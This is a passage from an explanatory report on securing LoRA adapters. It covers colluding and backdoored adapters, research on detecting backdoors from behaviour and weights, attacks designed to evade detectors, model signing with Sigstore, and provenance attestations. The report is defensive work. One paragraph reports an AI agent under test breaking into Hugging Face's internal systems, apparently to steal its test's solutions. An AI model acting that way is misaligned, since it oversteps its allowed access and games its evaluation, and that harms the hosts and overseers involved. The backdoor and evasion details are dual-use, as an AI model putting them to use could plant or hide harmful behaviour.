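Promptfoo's entry says that the attack affects systems that scan adapters one at a time, such as PEFTGuard, a classifier that looks for backdoors in an adapter's weights. The entry gives no success rates, so it is evidence that the attack can work but not of how often it does.

Two adapters that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model refuses a request whenever an internal danger score is above 5, and the base model gives a particular request a score of 10. Each adapter lowers the score by 3. With either adapter alone, the score is 7 and the model refuses, but with both it is 4 and the model complies. A reviewer who tested each adapter separately would see two correct refusals.

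Some ways of merging also create corrections that are in neither file. Liu and colleagues (2024) merged adapters by adding their matrices before multiplying them. Leaving out the scaling constants, this gives

$$W' = W + (B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2)$$

$$= W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

The first adapter contributes $B_1A_1$ and the second $B_2A_2$. If the merge sums the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately before multiplying them, it also produces $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$. These two products exist only after the merge, so a scan of either file alone can't measure them.

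This attack requires a service to apply the adapters at the same time. The document assistant selects one adapter per request, so having two colluding adapters in memory would not make it vulnerable. A LoRAX service that lets users merge adapters could be.

A company with 20 approved adapters has 190 pairs to test, which would take about 32 hours at ten minutes per test. Testing all 1,140 groups of three would take nearly eight days. Testing every combination of two or more, over a million in all, would take about 20 years. These figures don't account for the different strengths at which the adapters in each combination can be applied.

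Testing 190 pairs is manageable, although Promptfoo is right that testing every possible combination is "computationally intractable". A company can reduce the work further by testing only the combinations it needs and blocking the rest. Companies that can't impose such a limit could start, as Promptfoo advises, by testing adapters whose documentation recommends using them together, since an attacker may have written that recommendation. Promptfoo also advises filtering the model's answers, which could catch harmful ones from combinations nobody tested.

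### Testing behaviour without knowing the trigger

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested whether a defender could find a backdoor by trying a range of phrases. The adapters in the study were security filters that classified messages to an AI system as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to override the system's instructions. The poisoned adapters learned to classify an injection as harmless if it began by citing a particular internet standard (an RFC). They remained about 95% accurate on ordinary messages, the same as clean adapters, so a normal accuracy test would not have exposed them.

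The main comparison used 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lelle put each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and counted how often each adapter called the result harmless. Clean adapters almost never did, whichever phrase Lelle used. With a poisoned adapter, a few phrases worked much better than the rest, so Lelle measured the gap between the most effective phrase's success rate and the average. For one poisoned adapter, the best phrase worked 53% of the time and the average was 9%, a gap of 44 percentage points. For a clean adapter, the gap was 2 points.

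This gap separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the 4 clean ones, even when Lelle removed the exact trigger from the list but kept other RFC citations. With no RFC citations in the list, the method caught 25 of the 30. A second measure, based on the average alone, caught 26. The adapters they missed had backdoors that worked only some of the time.

So the probes work best when they share words with the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. It is also hard to predict which words will matter. The Qwen adapters responded to almost any RFC citation but much less to citations of other technical standards. Lelle's Llama 3.2 1B adapters, trained with the same trigger, responded mainly to its first word, "per". A Qwen backdoor trained with a different trigger phrase responded to none of the other kinds of phrase on the list.

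The absence of false alarms is weak evidence too. Lelle set the threshold just high enough for all four clean adapters to pass, so none of them could have caused a false alarm. A fifth clean adapter might have exceeded the threshold.

Another approach is to compare the probabilities a model gives to possible next words with and without the adapter. A backdoor may make the attacker's word slightly more likely even when the trigger is absent, without changing the model's answer. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried this on adapters for Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. The backdoored adapters made the model write code that contacted the wrong web host when the trigger was present.

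Bulut ran the model with and without each adapter on six ordinary programming tasks and listed the words that the adapter made more likely. A language model then read this list and a description of what the adapter was supposed to do. It flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters and 1 of 48 clean ones, without being given the trigger.

The method still depends on choosing suitable tasks. All six of Bulut's tasks involved web hosts, which the backdoor altered. To test the tax adapter this way, the company's engineers would need both typical tax questions and tasks that an attacker might target. Red Hat suggests including prompts with confidential-looking content, which would be sensible for an assistant that reads internal documents.

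### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

A detector that could recognise a backdoor from the weights would work without guessing the trigger or running the model. Lelle tried this on the same 34 adapters. Each adapter corrects 196 matrices, and Lelle calculated the root mean square of the numbers in each correction, which measures their typical size. The detector used the standard deviation of these 196 values.

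Every poisoned adapter had a higher standard deviation than every clean one, but the lowest poisoned value was only 1% above the highest clean value. Lelle then tried both detectors on other base models. The table gives the results for the weight statistic as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

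| Base model | Behavioural probes, with the original threshold | Original weight statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | All 34 adapters correct, with RFC citations on the list | AUC 1.00 on 34 adapters |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | All 7 adapters correct, 6 of them poisoned | AUC about 0.65 on 23 adapters |
| Llama 3.2 1B | All 4 adapters correct, 3 of them poisoned | AUC 0.56 on 6 adapters |

The probes transferred better than the weight statistic, but they were tested on very few adapters and always with the same trigger. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the random starting point of training affected the weight statistic more than poisoning did. Lelle tried 19 such statistics on this model, and the best caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm.

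On the Llama model, four other weight statistics perfectly separated the three clean adapters from the three poisoned ones. With so few adapters, this could easily be luck. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would have a one-in-ten chance of separating two groups of three, whichever group scored higher, and Lelle had many statistics to choose from.

The right threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. Lelle's threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A company would therefore need a separate threshold for each rank and base model.

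Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) had better results with a trained detector in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. The detector used 20 measurements from an adapter's corrections to the attention matrices in one layer. For each of three model families, the researchers trained it on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned ones. It classified all of them correctly.

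This test is much larger than Lelle's, but the new adapters closely resembled those used for training because the researchers made all of them, with the same rank and the same two triggers. A company would need its own collection of poisoned adapters for each model family, and an attacker might use a trigger or training method that isn't in the collection.

The two studies also differ on which measurements reveal a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of a correction was one of their least useful measurements, and that its concentration in a few directions was one of the better ones. Lelle found nearly the reverse, with size working well and most measures of concentration close to chance. Lelle also traced the backdoor mainly to the feed-forward layers, which the other detector doesn't examine. The most likely explanation is that the signs of a backdoor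 depend on the model, the task and the training method, which would make a universal weight scanner hard to build.

Bulut reports similar results. In the main experiment, a language model read a one-page summary of how training had changed a model's weights. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models whose weights had been fully retrained and 7 of 320 clean ones, but none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. For adapters, running the model on six tasks was far more informative than reading the weights.

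*Z-PEFT* (2026) trains a detector on one set of clean and backdoored adapters, then tests it on attacks and datasets that weren't in that set. The detector outperformed earlier ones. This test is closer to what a company needs, because the company won't know in advance which attack to expect.

### Attackers who know about the detectors

Bulut and Puertolas Merenciano's team each tested their detectors against attackers who weren't trying to avoid detection. A real attacker could download a published detector and keep changing an adapter until the adapter passed.

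Some researchers have already designed attacks to evade detection. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues added backdoors to six public adapters without the original training data. They report that their attack resists existing defences better than earlier attacks did. Colluding LoRA evades detection differently, by leaving each file looking harmless.

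Scanning may also have a theoretical limit. Kaplan cites a 2022 result by Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that some machine-learning models can have backdoors that are cryptographically undetectable even to someone who can read all the weights. The result isn't specific to language models, but it means no one should expect a scanner that can certify every possible adapter as safe. The backdoors attackers actually use may still be detectable.

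### What a scan result is worth

The rarer harmful adapters are, the less likely a warning is to be correct. Suppose a model hub checks 1,000 adapters, one of which has a backdoor, with a method as accurate as Bulut's comparison of outputs. The method would probably flag the harmful adapter, but also about 21 clean ones. Only about one warning in 25 would be correct, so the hub would need people or further tests to check the flagged adapters.

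A company with three adapters can investigate every warning by hand, and a clean result is also useful. If its engineers thought there was a 1% chance that the tax adapter had a backdoor, passing this test would reduce that to about 0.15%. This assumes the backdoor is as easy to detect as the ones Bulut tested. An attacker who had practised against the same test could pass it far more often, and the engineers would then learn much less from a clean result.

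## What does a signature on a model prove?

Even after testing, the document assistant's engineers may be unsure whether the tax adapter is harmful. A signature at least lets them check whether it came from the contractor they hired. If the signature verifies, someone with the contractor's key or login signed exactly those files.

### From a folder of files to one signature

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing all the files in a model's or adapter's folder at once. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a standard for models of any format and size.

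Suppose the contractor's folder contains the adapter's weights, its configuration file and README. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains what the signing program does with such a folder:

1. It computes a digest of every file.
2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. It turns the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about files.
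4. It signs the statement and puts both the statement and the signature in an envelope.
5. It stores the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, together with the public key, certificate or log entry that a recipient needs for checking.

The manifest could look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

```text
adapter_model.safetensors   7a31e0...
adapter_config.json         c04e9b...
README.md                   19bd52...
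```

The program signs only this short list, but the digests tie the signature to every byte of the three files. The bundle is a separate file, so the contractor can upload it beside the adapter without changing the adapter.

If the contractor signed each file separately, someone could combine this month's weights with last month's configuration file, and both signatures would verify. Red Hat gives this as a reason not to sign model files one by one. Signing the folder as a single archive would also keep the files together, but a recipient who needed only the configuration file would have to download and check the entire archive.

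### Keys, certificates and logins

OMS lets the contractor sign in several ways, which differ mainly in how the company learns whose signature it is checking.

With a bare key pair, the company has to get the contractor's public key from a source it trusts, and the contractor has to keep the private key secret for as long as anyone relies on it.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or organisation. If the company trusts the certificate authority that issued the certificate, it can accept a key it has never seen. OMS also allows self-signed certificates. Nobody else has vouched for these, so the company must obtain them as carefully as a bare key.

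With Sigstore, an open-source signing service, the contractor doesn't have to store a key. The contractor logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub, and the signing program creates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that connects the public key to the login. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The program signs the manifest and records the event in a public log. An automated training job can sign under its own identity in the same way.

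The certificate will have expired by the time the company downloads the adapter. The company can still verify the signature, because the log entry shows that the contractor signed while the certificate was valid. The public log also shows who else signed and when, so a company that wants to keep this information private can run its own Sigstore.

### Checking the tax adapter

To check the adapter, the company's verification program needs the folder, the bundle and the expected signer's identity. With Sigstore, that identity is the contractor's email address and the provider that confirmed it at login. The program checks the certificate, the log entry and the signature. It also computes the digests of the files in the folder and compares them with those in the manifest.

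| What the company receives | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor's three files, unchanged | Succeeds | All three digests match |
| The same files with one weight changed | Fails | The weights file has a different digest |
| The three files and an extra one | Fails by default | The manifest doesn't list the extra file |
| The three files with another person's signature | Fails | The certificate contains a different identity |
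| A changed configuration file that the contractor left out when signing and the company excludes from checking | Succeeds | The manifest has no digest for that file |

Verification also fails if a file is missing. After Red Hat signed a 2-billion-parameter Granite model from IBM and deleted its configuration file, the program reported a "signature mismatch".

Leaving the configuration file out of the signature would be a serious mistake, because someone could then change the strength of the adapter's correction and the signature check would still pass.

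Operators can also turn off the protection against extra files. Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that makes the program ignore files in the folder that are not in the manifest. This is convenient if a download tool leaves its own files there. But some loaders look for optional files by name, so an attacker who added a chat template to a base model's folder, for example, might be able to insert an instruction into every prompt.

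### IBM's instructions for Granite

IBM publishes a command for verifying its Granite models, though it calls model signing an experimental feature. The command specifies an IBM email address as the signer and IBM's own login service as the identity provider. It excludes `.git`, which holds Git's internal records and can differ between copies of the same repository, and `.gitattributes`, which contains settings for how Git handles files. Neither affects how the model runs, so little is lost by excluding them. The exclusions may be redundant, since the program ignores Git-related paths by default, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, which documents the version that IBM's instructions install.

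IBM also tells users to make sure that Git has downloaded the large weight files. Git can leave a small placeholder for a large file, which would make the check fail even if nobody had tampered with the model. After a failure, engineers should keep the model out of service and try a fresh download before concluding that someone has attacked them.

The signer's address is in lower case in IBM's explanation but has two capital letters in the command. A program that compares addresses exactly would treat these as two different signers.

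### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signed models have a badge on their pages. Users verify NGC models with NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature on Meta's Llama 3.1, one of NVIDIA's examples, shows that NVIDIA released those files but is not direct evidence that Meta made them.

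NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the certificate from the same service as the model and the signature. An attacker who controlled that service could supply a matching set of all three. A company can reduce this risk by obtaining the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and keeping its own copy.

HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, describes NGC and Google's Kaggle as "actively adopting" the standard. That wording doesn't show how many Kaggle models, if any, users can already verify.

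Signing was very rare on Hugging Face when researchers last counted. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Only two organisations verified by Hugging Face had a repository with signed commits. The count covers Git signatures, which developers attach to commits, and predates OMS. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for OMS signatures or for adapters.

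An outsider would also have had trouble checking those Git signatures. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face did not make its users' public keys available, so the researchers used the hub's own web pages to see which signatures were valid, a method that requires trusting the hub.

### Why it matters that someone signs outside the hub

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for its ability to exploit software flaws got into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a data-processing machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

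Hugging Face published a fuller account later that month, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent was apparently trying to steal the solutions to its test. It also moved into the systems Hugging Face uses to manage its source code. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected to the test. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models.

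Users had to rely on Hugging Face for that finding. If a different intruder had gained enough access to replace the tax adapter, they might also have been able to change the digest on its web page. But a valid signature in the contractor's name would have required the contractor's key or login, which Hugging Face doesn't need to have. A company that checked for this signature would have rejected the replacement without waiting for an investigation.

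A digest that the company had recorded before the break-in would have protected the company equally well, but only for that version of the adapter. The signature is more useful for a first download or an update, when the company has no earlier digest to compare against.

Sigstore suggests that hubs could sign models at upload if their developers haven't. The hub's signature would help detect changes made after the upload, for example on a mirror. But it can't reveal changes made before the upload, and an intruder who took over the hub's signing system could sign a harmful replacement.

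These reasons support OpenSSF's recommendation to sign a model during training and verify it whenever someone uses it, including when they upload it to a hub, select it for an application or use it to make another model. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an add-on that validates signed models for services on Kubernetes.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A contractor can sign a harmful adapter, knowingly or not, so the company still has to test signed adapters. Red Hat's backdoored adapter, for example, would have passed verification if its maker had signed it. The company also has to decide whose signatures to accept. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) advises users to decide this before they check a signature, and to trust a signer less if a claim turns out to be false. The company can then use the signature to find everything else it accepted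 from the same signer.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that a file is the latest version. Suppose the contractor signs one adapter in March and a corrected one in June, after the tax rules change. Someone who can interfere with the company's downloads could supply the March adapter instead, and its signature would still verify. If the company has pinned the June adapter's digest, its software will reject the March one.

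A service that accepts updates automatically can't rely on a fixed digest. It could use the times in Sigstore's log to refuse any adapter that the contractor signed before the one it already has. This wouldn't protect a new server, which has no earlier adapter to compare. The contractor could also publish a signed list of current versions that expires after a few days, so that an attacker couldn't keep presenting an old list. The Update Framework, a system for distributing software updates safely, works this way, and Sigstore uses it to distribute the keys its users should trust.

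An attacker who steals the contractor's private key can produce signatures that are indistinguishable from the contractor's. Sigstore doesn't use long-lived signing keys, so there is none to steal, but an attacker with the contractor's login can get a new certificate. If a training system signs models automatically, malware in that system might be able to use its signing identity, much as the LiteLLM attackers used stolen publishing credentials.

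Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to monitor the public log for their own identity, so that they notice signatures they didn't make. The contractor would learn of the theft only after the attacker had signed something, and by then the company might have loaded it. If the company waited a day or two before accepting a new version, the contractor would have time to raise the alarm. The log also records when each signature was made, so the company can go on trusting signatures from before the theft. With a bare key and no independent record of time, an attacker could backdate a forged signature, so the company would have to doubt every signature made with that key.

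Some failures come from the verifier's settings. Anyone who can log in to Sigstore's public service can sign a model, so an attacker can put a valid signature on a harmful adapter under their own name. A program that checks only whether the signature is valid would accept the adapter. Signing with a bare key can fail the same way if the program uses whichever public key it finds in the bundle, since an attacker who replaces the adapter can replace the bundle too.

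The company can prevent this by recording the expected signer for each repository. A single list of trusted signers would be weaker, because the contractor, or someone with the contractor's login, could then replace the base model as well as the tax adapter. The program must also reject unsigned files, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the check by deleting the signature.

Finally, a company can apply a correctly signed adapter to the wrong base model. The signature covers the adapter's folder, which normally doesn't contain the base model's weights. It protects the base model's name in the configuration file, and vLLM's resolvers check that name. But if the base model's owner has published new weights under the old name, the names will match and the signature will verify, even though the contractor never tested the adapter with the new weights.

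The contractor could add the base model's digest to the signed folder, but this helps only if the company's loader checks the base model in use against it. The company's engineers could also put the base model and the adapter in one folder, test them together and sign the result, because Maruseac and colleagues designed OMS so that one signature can cover several related artifacts. The company's servers would then check for the company's own signature, which would show that its engineers had approved that pair.

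### Signatures that have to last

A signature is useful only while nobody can forge it. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The statement doesn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether they include the ones that protect model signatures. It describes no immediate threat to the public, and says the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics. A company that checks an adapter this week and records its digest therefore has little reason to change what it does. But if it expects to rely on a signature for ten years, it should plan to sign the model again under one of the post-quantum standards while it still trusts the old signature,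 because anyone who broke the old algorithm before then could forge the contractor's signature on a different file.

An attacker can store encrypted messages today and read them once the encryption fails, but Sigstore (2025) pointed out that this doesn't work against signatures that use post-quantum algorithms. A forger needs a victim who still accepts the old algorithm, so a company can protect itself by rejecting it in time. Sigstore concluded that ordinary internet users needn't be very worried, but that was before the December announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved the deadline for switching their own systems to the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Google and Microsoft, also supported a faster move.

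The signing tools only partly support the new standards. Most of Sigstore uses an older elliptic-curve algorithm, ECDSA, by default. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes changes that let users choose among several algorithms. The company also implemented ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature algorithms, to show that the new design could support it. Sigstore had already added ML-DSA to the specification for its bundle format, which OMS also uses. But it planned to keep its public service on the older algorithms until Go, the programming language it uses, had a reliable and well-vetted implementation of ML-DSA.

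*Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) presents three prototypes and lists the timetable for adopting them as an open question. One adds ML-DSA signatures to the log, so someone who had broken ECDSA could still forge a certificate but couldn't tamper with the log unnoticed. The other two also protect the certificates. One gives each certificate a second signature, and the other signs certificates in batches. In Conner's comparison, the signature on the artifact still uses an older algorithm under all three, so the contractor would also need an ML-DSA key.

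Post-quantum signatures are much larger than classical ones. An ECDSA signature takes up about 70 bytes, while an ML-DSA signature takes up at least 3,300 at the security levels Conner considered. A complete bundle would grow from 6.5 kilobytes to between 15 and 44, depending on the prototype. That increase matters for a log with millions of entries, but even the largest bundle adds only about 0.13% to a 34-megabyte adapter download.

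During the changeover, a bundle might contain both an old and a new signature. If the company's program accepted either one, an attacker able to forge the old kind could do so and remove the new one. Sigstore lists this among the problems it still has to solve. The company's own settings should therefore determine which signatures a file must have. Trail of Bits explains that some programs that check login tokens let the token specify its own algorithm, and attackers got in with forged tokens that specified "none".

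## What does a provenance attestation add to a signature?

A signature on the tax adapter shows who vouched for its files. A provenance attestation adds a record of how the contractor made them, in a form a program can check.

The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes provenance claims from integrity claims, which give a model's digest, and from property claims, such as a test score. Different parties can make claims about the same adapter. For example, the contractor's training platform could sign a record of the training, and an independent tester could sign a score.

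### A statement about particular files

Many attestations use a format from in-toto, an open-source framework for recording the steps that produce a piece of software. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement's subject as the list of files it applies to, with their digests, and its predicate as the claim about those files. The predicate type identifies the kind of claim, so that a program can interpret it correctly.

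The contractor's model signature already uses an in-toto statement, but only to list the files and their digests.

Programs match statements to files only by digest, so a statement still applies if someone renames the adapter's weights file, but not if the contractor retrains the adapter and keeps the old filename. The company should look up every file it loads, including the configuration file.

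### An attestation for the tax adapter

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software while people build and distribute it. It defines a predicate that records which platform ran a build, what inputs it used and what process it followed. Google (2023) proposed using SLSA for machine-learning models too, which means treating a training run as a build.

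An attestation for the tax adapter could look like this, with words in capitals in place of real identifiers:

```json
{
  "_type": "IN-TOTO-STATEMENT-V1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "adapter_model.safetensors",
      "digest": { "sha256": "ADAPTER-WEIGHTS-DIGEST" } },
    { "name": "adapter_config.json",
      "digest": { "sha256": "ADAPTER-CONFIG-DIGEST" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA-PROVENANCE-V1",
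  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "LORA-TRAINING-V1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "baseModel": "example-base/model-7b",
        "dataset": "tax-questions",
        "trainingCode": "example-tax/training",
        "rank": 16
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "base-model",
          "digest": { "sha256": "BASE-MODEL-DIGEST" } },
        { "name": "dataset",
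          "digest": { "sha256": "DATASET-DIGEST" } },
        { "name": "training-code",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "TRAINING-COMMIT" } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "EXAMPLE-TRAINING-PLATFORM" }
    }
  }
}
```

The external parameters are the contractor's instructions to the platform, which identify the base model, dataset and code by name. The resolved dependencies identify the exact versions that the platform fetched. The base model consists of several files, so its digest here is computed from a list of the files' digests. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests computing a single digest of this kind so that other records can refer to the whole model.

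A real record could contain much more. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes also recording software versions, training settings, random seeds, the type of processor and a checksum of the training logs. It is a position paper and has no experimental results yet.

The company also has to decide whose signature it accepts for each platform. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a statement under their own name that lists the contractor's training platform as the builder. SLSA therefore requires users to accept only specific pairs of signer and builder. It also advises them to reject external parameters they don't recognise, since an unexpected setting could have changed the result.

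### Was the adapter made for this base model?

A valid signature on the adapter doesn't show whether the owner of `example-base/model-7b` has since published new weights under the old name. The attestation gives the digest of the base model used in the training run, which the company can compare with the digest of the base model it is about to serve. If they differ, the company knows that the contractor trained the adapter on different files.

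| Question | Signature alone | With the attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the adapter since it was signed? | Yes or no | Yes or no |
| Which base model did the contractor use? | At most a name, from the configuration file | The exact files |
| Which adapters used a dataset that later turned out to contain errors? | No answer | Every adapter whose attestation lists that dataset's digest |
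| Which training code produced the adapter? | No answer | The exact commit |
| Does the adapter behave safely? | No answer | No answer |

The adapter may still work well with a base model that has a different digest. The company might serve a quantized copy of the base model, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. At four bits per weight, the 14-gigabyte model would take about 3.5 gigabytes and have a different digest. The engineers would then need evidence that the smaller file came from the model the contractor used.

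### What the SLSA levels would mean for training

SLSA 1.2, the current version, has four build levels, numbered 0 to 3. SLSA's *Build* describes them for software packages, so applying them to a training run takes some interpretation.

| Level | What SLSA requires | What it would mean for the tax adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | The contractor delivers the adapter without a record of its training |
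| Build L1 | The platform records how it made the artifact, though the record may be incomplete or unsigned | The record could reveal that someone used last year's dataset by mistake, but it would be easy to forge |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform generates the record and signs it | Nobody could change the adapter or its record after training without detection, but an attack during training might be easy |
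| Build L3 | The platform also isolates runs from one another and keeps the signing key away from the user's code | Forging the record would require exploiting a flaw in the platform that most attackers couldn't exploit |

Training jobs could be difficult to isolate because a platform may save processed datasets and partly trained models for later jobs to reuse. At Build L3, one job must not be able to put false data into a cache that another job uses. The provenance must also list all external parameters at this level, so an engineer couldn't log in halfway through the run and change a setting without leaving a record.

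A level applies only to the step that produced the artifact. Under SLSA, an artifact's level is independent of the levels of its dependencies, so an adapter from a Build L3 platform may have a base model with no provenance.

Even at Build L3, the list of dependencies is only a best effort. The contractor's training script could download extra examples that the platform doesn't detect. The attestation would still correctly identify the script's commit, and a reviewer who read the script might find the download, but the dataset's digest would not cover everything the adapter was trained on.

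### A training service that forbids custom code

One way to get a more complete record is to stop users from running their own code. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype training service that does this. Users submit a model, a dataset and training settings through an API, and the service runs a fixed training program in a restricted container.

After training, the worker that ran the job computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs and outputs, including the dataset, model and performance figures, and records them in a signed in-toto link file. It then generates and signs an AIBOM in CycloneDX format that refers to this file. Every job gets an AIBOM, and users don't write any part of it by hand.

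The researchers measured the overhead on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Training for 5 passes through the data took 13.1 seconds on average, and generating the AIBOM took 0.39 seconds, about 3% of the training time. For 100 passes, training took 230.8 seconds and generating the AIBOM took 0.38 seconds, less than 0.2%. Extra passes don't make the files larger, so these figures don't show how long the service would need for a 14-gigabyte base model.

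A verifier can check the signed AIBOM together with its link file, or the link file alone. The service can also compare one uploaded file with its recorded digest, or recheck every file in storage. Vandendriessche and colleagues conclude that the service reliably detects changes to all artifacts, but they base this on an analysis of possible attacks and do not report how many tampering attempts were made or detected. Digest checks should catch any file that someone changes after training, but the analysis is weaker evidence that the service would withstand an attack during training.

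The service bans custom code because such code could falsify the AIBOM, skip the step that creates it or change the files before the worker computes their digests. The ban doesn't remove this risk entirely, because some model files can contain code. The prototype therefore loads models in a safe mode inside isolated containers, and the researchers suggest moving to a safer file format.

The drawback is that the prototype supports only classification and regression on images and tables, using the TensorFlow library, so the contractor couldn't use it to train the tax adapter. To support LoRA, the service's operators would have to review a new training program and add it to the fixed set.

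SLSA's Build L3 is more flexible, because users can run their own code as long as it can't reach the signing key or affect other jobs. But when a platform runs unknown code, it's harder to be sure which data the code used. A contractor who needed custom training code could reduce this uncertainty by blocking the job's network access and giving it only the files on the dependency list.

### Connecting records from different companies

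AIBoMGen covers only the training step and doesn't yet link one AIBOM to the next automatically. *TAIBOM*, by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, addresses this problem with a data model that connects signed records of datasets, code, weights and running systems. Each result refers back to its sources, so evidence about a dataset can stay linked to the model when another company uses it in a service.

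For the tax adapter, a publisher could sign a record of the tax-question dataset it supplied. The contractor's training record would refer to that record and to the training code, and the company's service record would refer to the resulting weights. If the publisher later withdrew the dataset, the company could follow these links to find every service that depended on it. The links would also help find models trained with a software library that turned out to have a security flaw.

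Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with their models) in four use cases. They rate TAIBOM best in all four, but they designed it, and they compared features without measuring results. They also fault CycloneDX for lacking cryptographic links between models and their training data. AIBoMGen partly addresses this criticism by combining a CycloneDX document with signatures and an in-toto record.

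One of TAIBOM's four use cases is "data poisoning detection". TAIBOM can detect changes made to a dataset after its publisher signed it, but not harmful examples that were already in the dataset when it was signed. Safronov and colleagues caution that "trusted" doesn't necessarily mean "secure".

TAIBOM's chain also depends on the honesty of everyone who signs a record. If the contractor signs a false list of datasets, every later record can still refer to that list correctly. AIBoMGen reduces this risk for the training step by having the service, rather than the contractor, record what happened.

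### When an attacker gets inside the builder

In May 2026, attackers published malicious packages with valid provenance attestations. They compromised 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and released 84 malicious versions on npm. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attackers used a shared cache to get their code into TanStack's release process. The code then took the temporary credential that identified the process and used it to publish the packages. The attestations correctly identified TanStack's repository, its release process and the build platform, so a check for the expected builder would have passed.

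Several reports said these packages had Build L3 attestations. According to SLSA, npm's provenance reaches only Build L2, which doesn't require isolation between builds. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument that a Build L3 platform would have blocked this attack is convincing, because the L3 requirements explicitly rule out this kind of cache poisoning. A company that relies on the contractor's attestations should therefore find out which level the training platform actually meets.

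The attack also left evidence outside the attestations. Both build runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that an alert for packages from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. The company could similarly check the training platform's logs and reject any adapter whose run failed.

Another defence is for an independent party to repeat the build on separate machines and compare the results. This works well for software that produces identical files each time. It is harder for adapters, because two untampered training runs on graphics processors often give slightly different weights. Their digests would differ, so the company would have to compare how the two adapters behave instead.

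### A correct record of harmful data

If Red Hat had trained its backdoored adapter on an uncompromised platform at Build L3, the attestation would have recorded the correct digest for the poisoned dataset, and every check would have passed. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in AIBoMGen, which checks a dataset's structure but not its quality or purpose.

An auditor who gets the tax dataset from the contractor can still use the digest to confirm that it is the one used in training, then look for suspicious examples. But if the contractor has deleted the data or refuses to share it, the auditor can't tell from the digest what was in it.

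The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could change it before publication. If an insider altered an adapter during that time, an attestation made only at publication could pair the altered adapter's digest with an accurate description of the original training run.

### Merged and quantized adapters

Suppose the company merges the tax adapter into the base model to speed up its answers, then quantizes the result to save memory. Neither the contractor's attestation nor the base model's signature applies to the new file, because it has a new digest. The company can keep the new file linked to the original adapter and base model by treating each change as another build.

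| Step | Inputs to record | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Base model, tax dataset, training code and settings | Tax adapter |
| Merging | Base model, tax adapter, merging program and strength of the correction | Merged model |
| Quantizing | Merged model, quantization program and method | Smaller model that the company serves |

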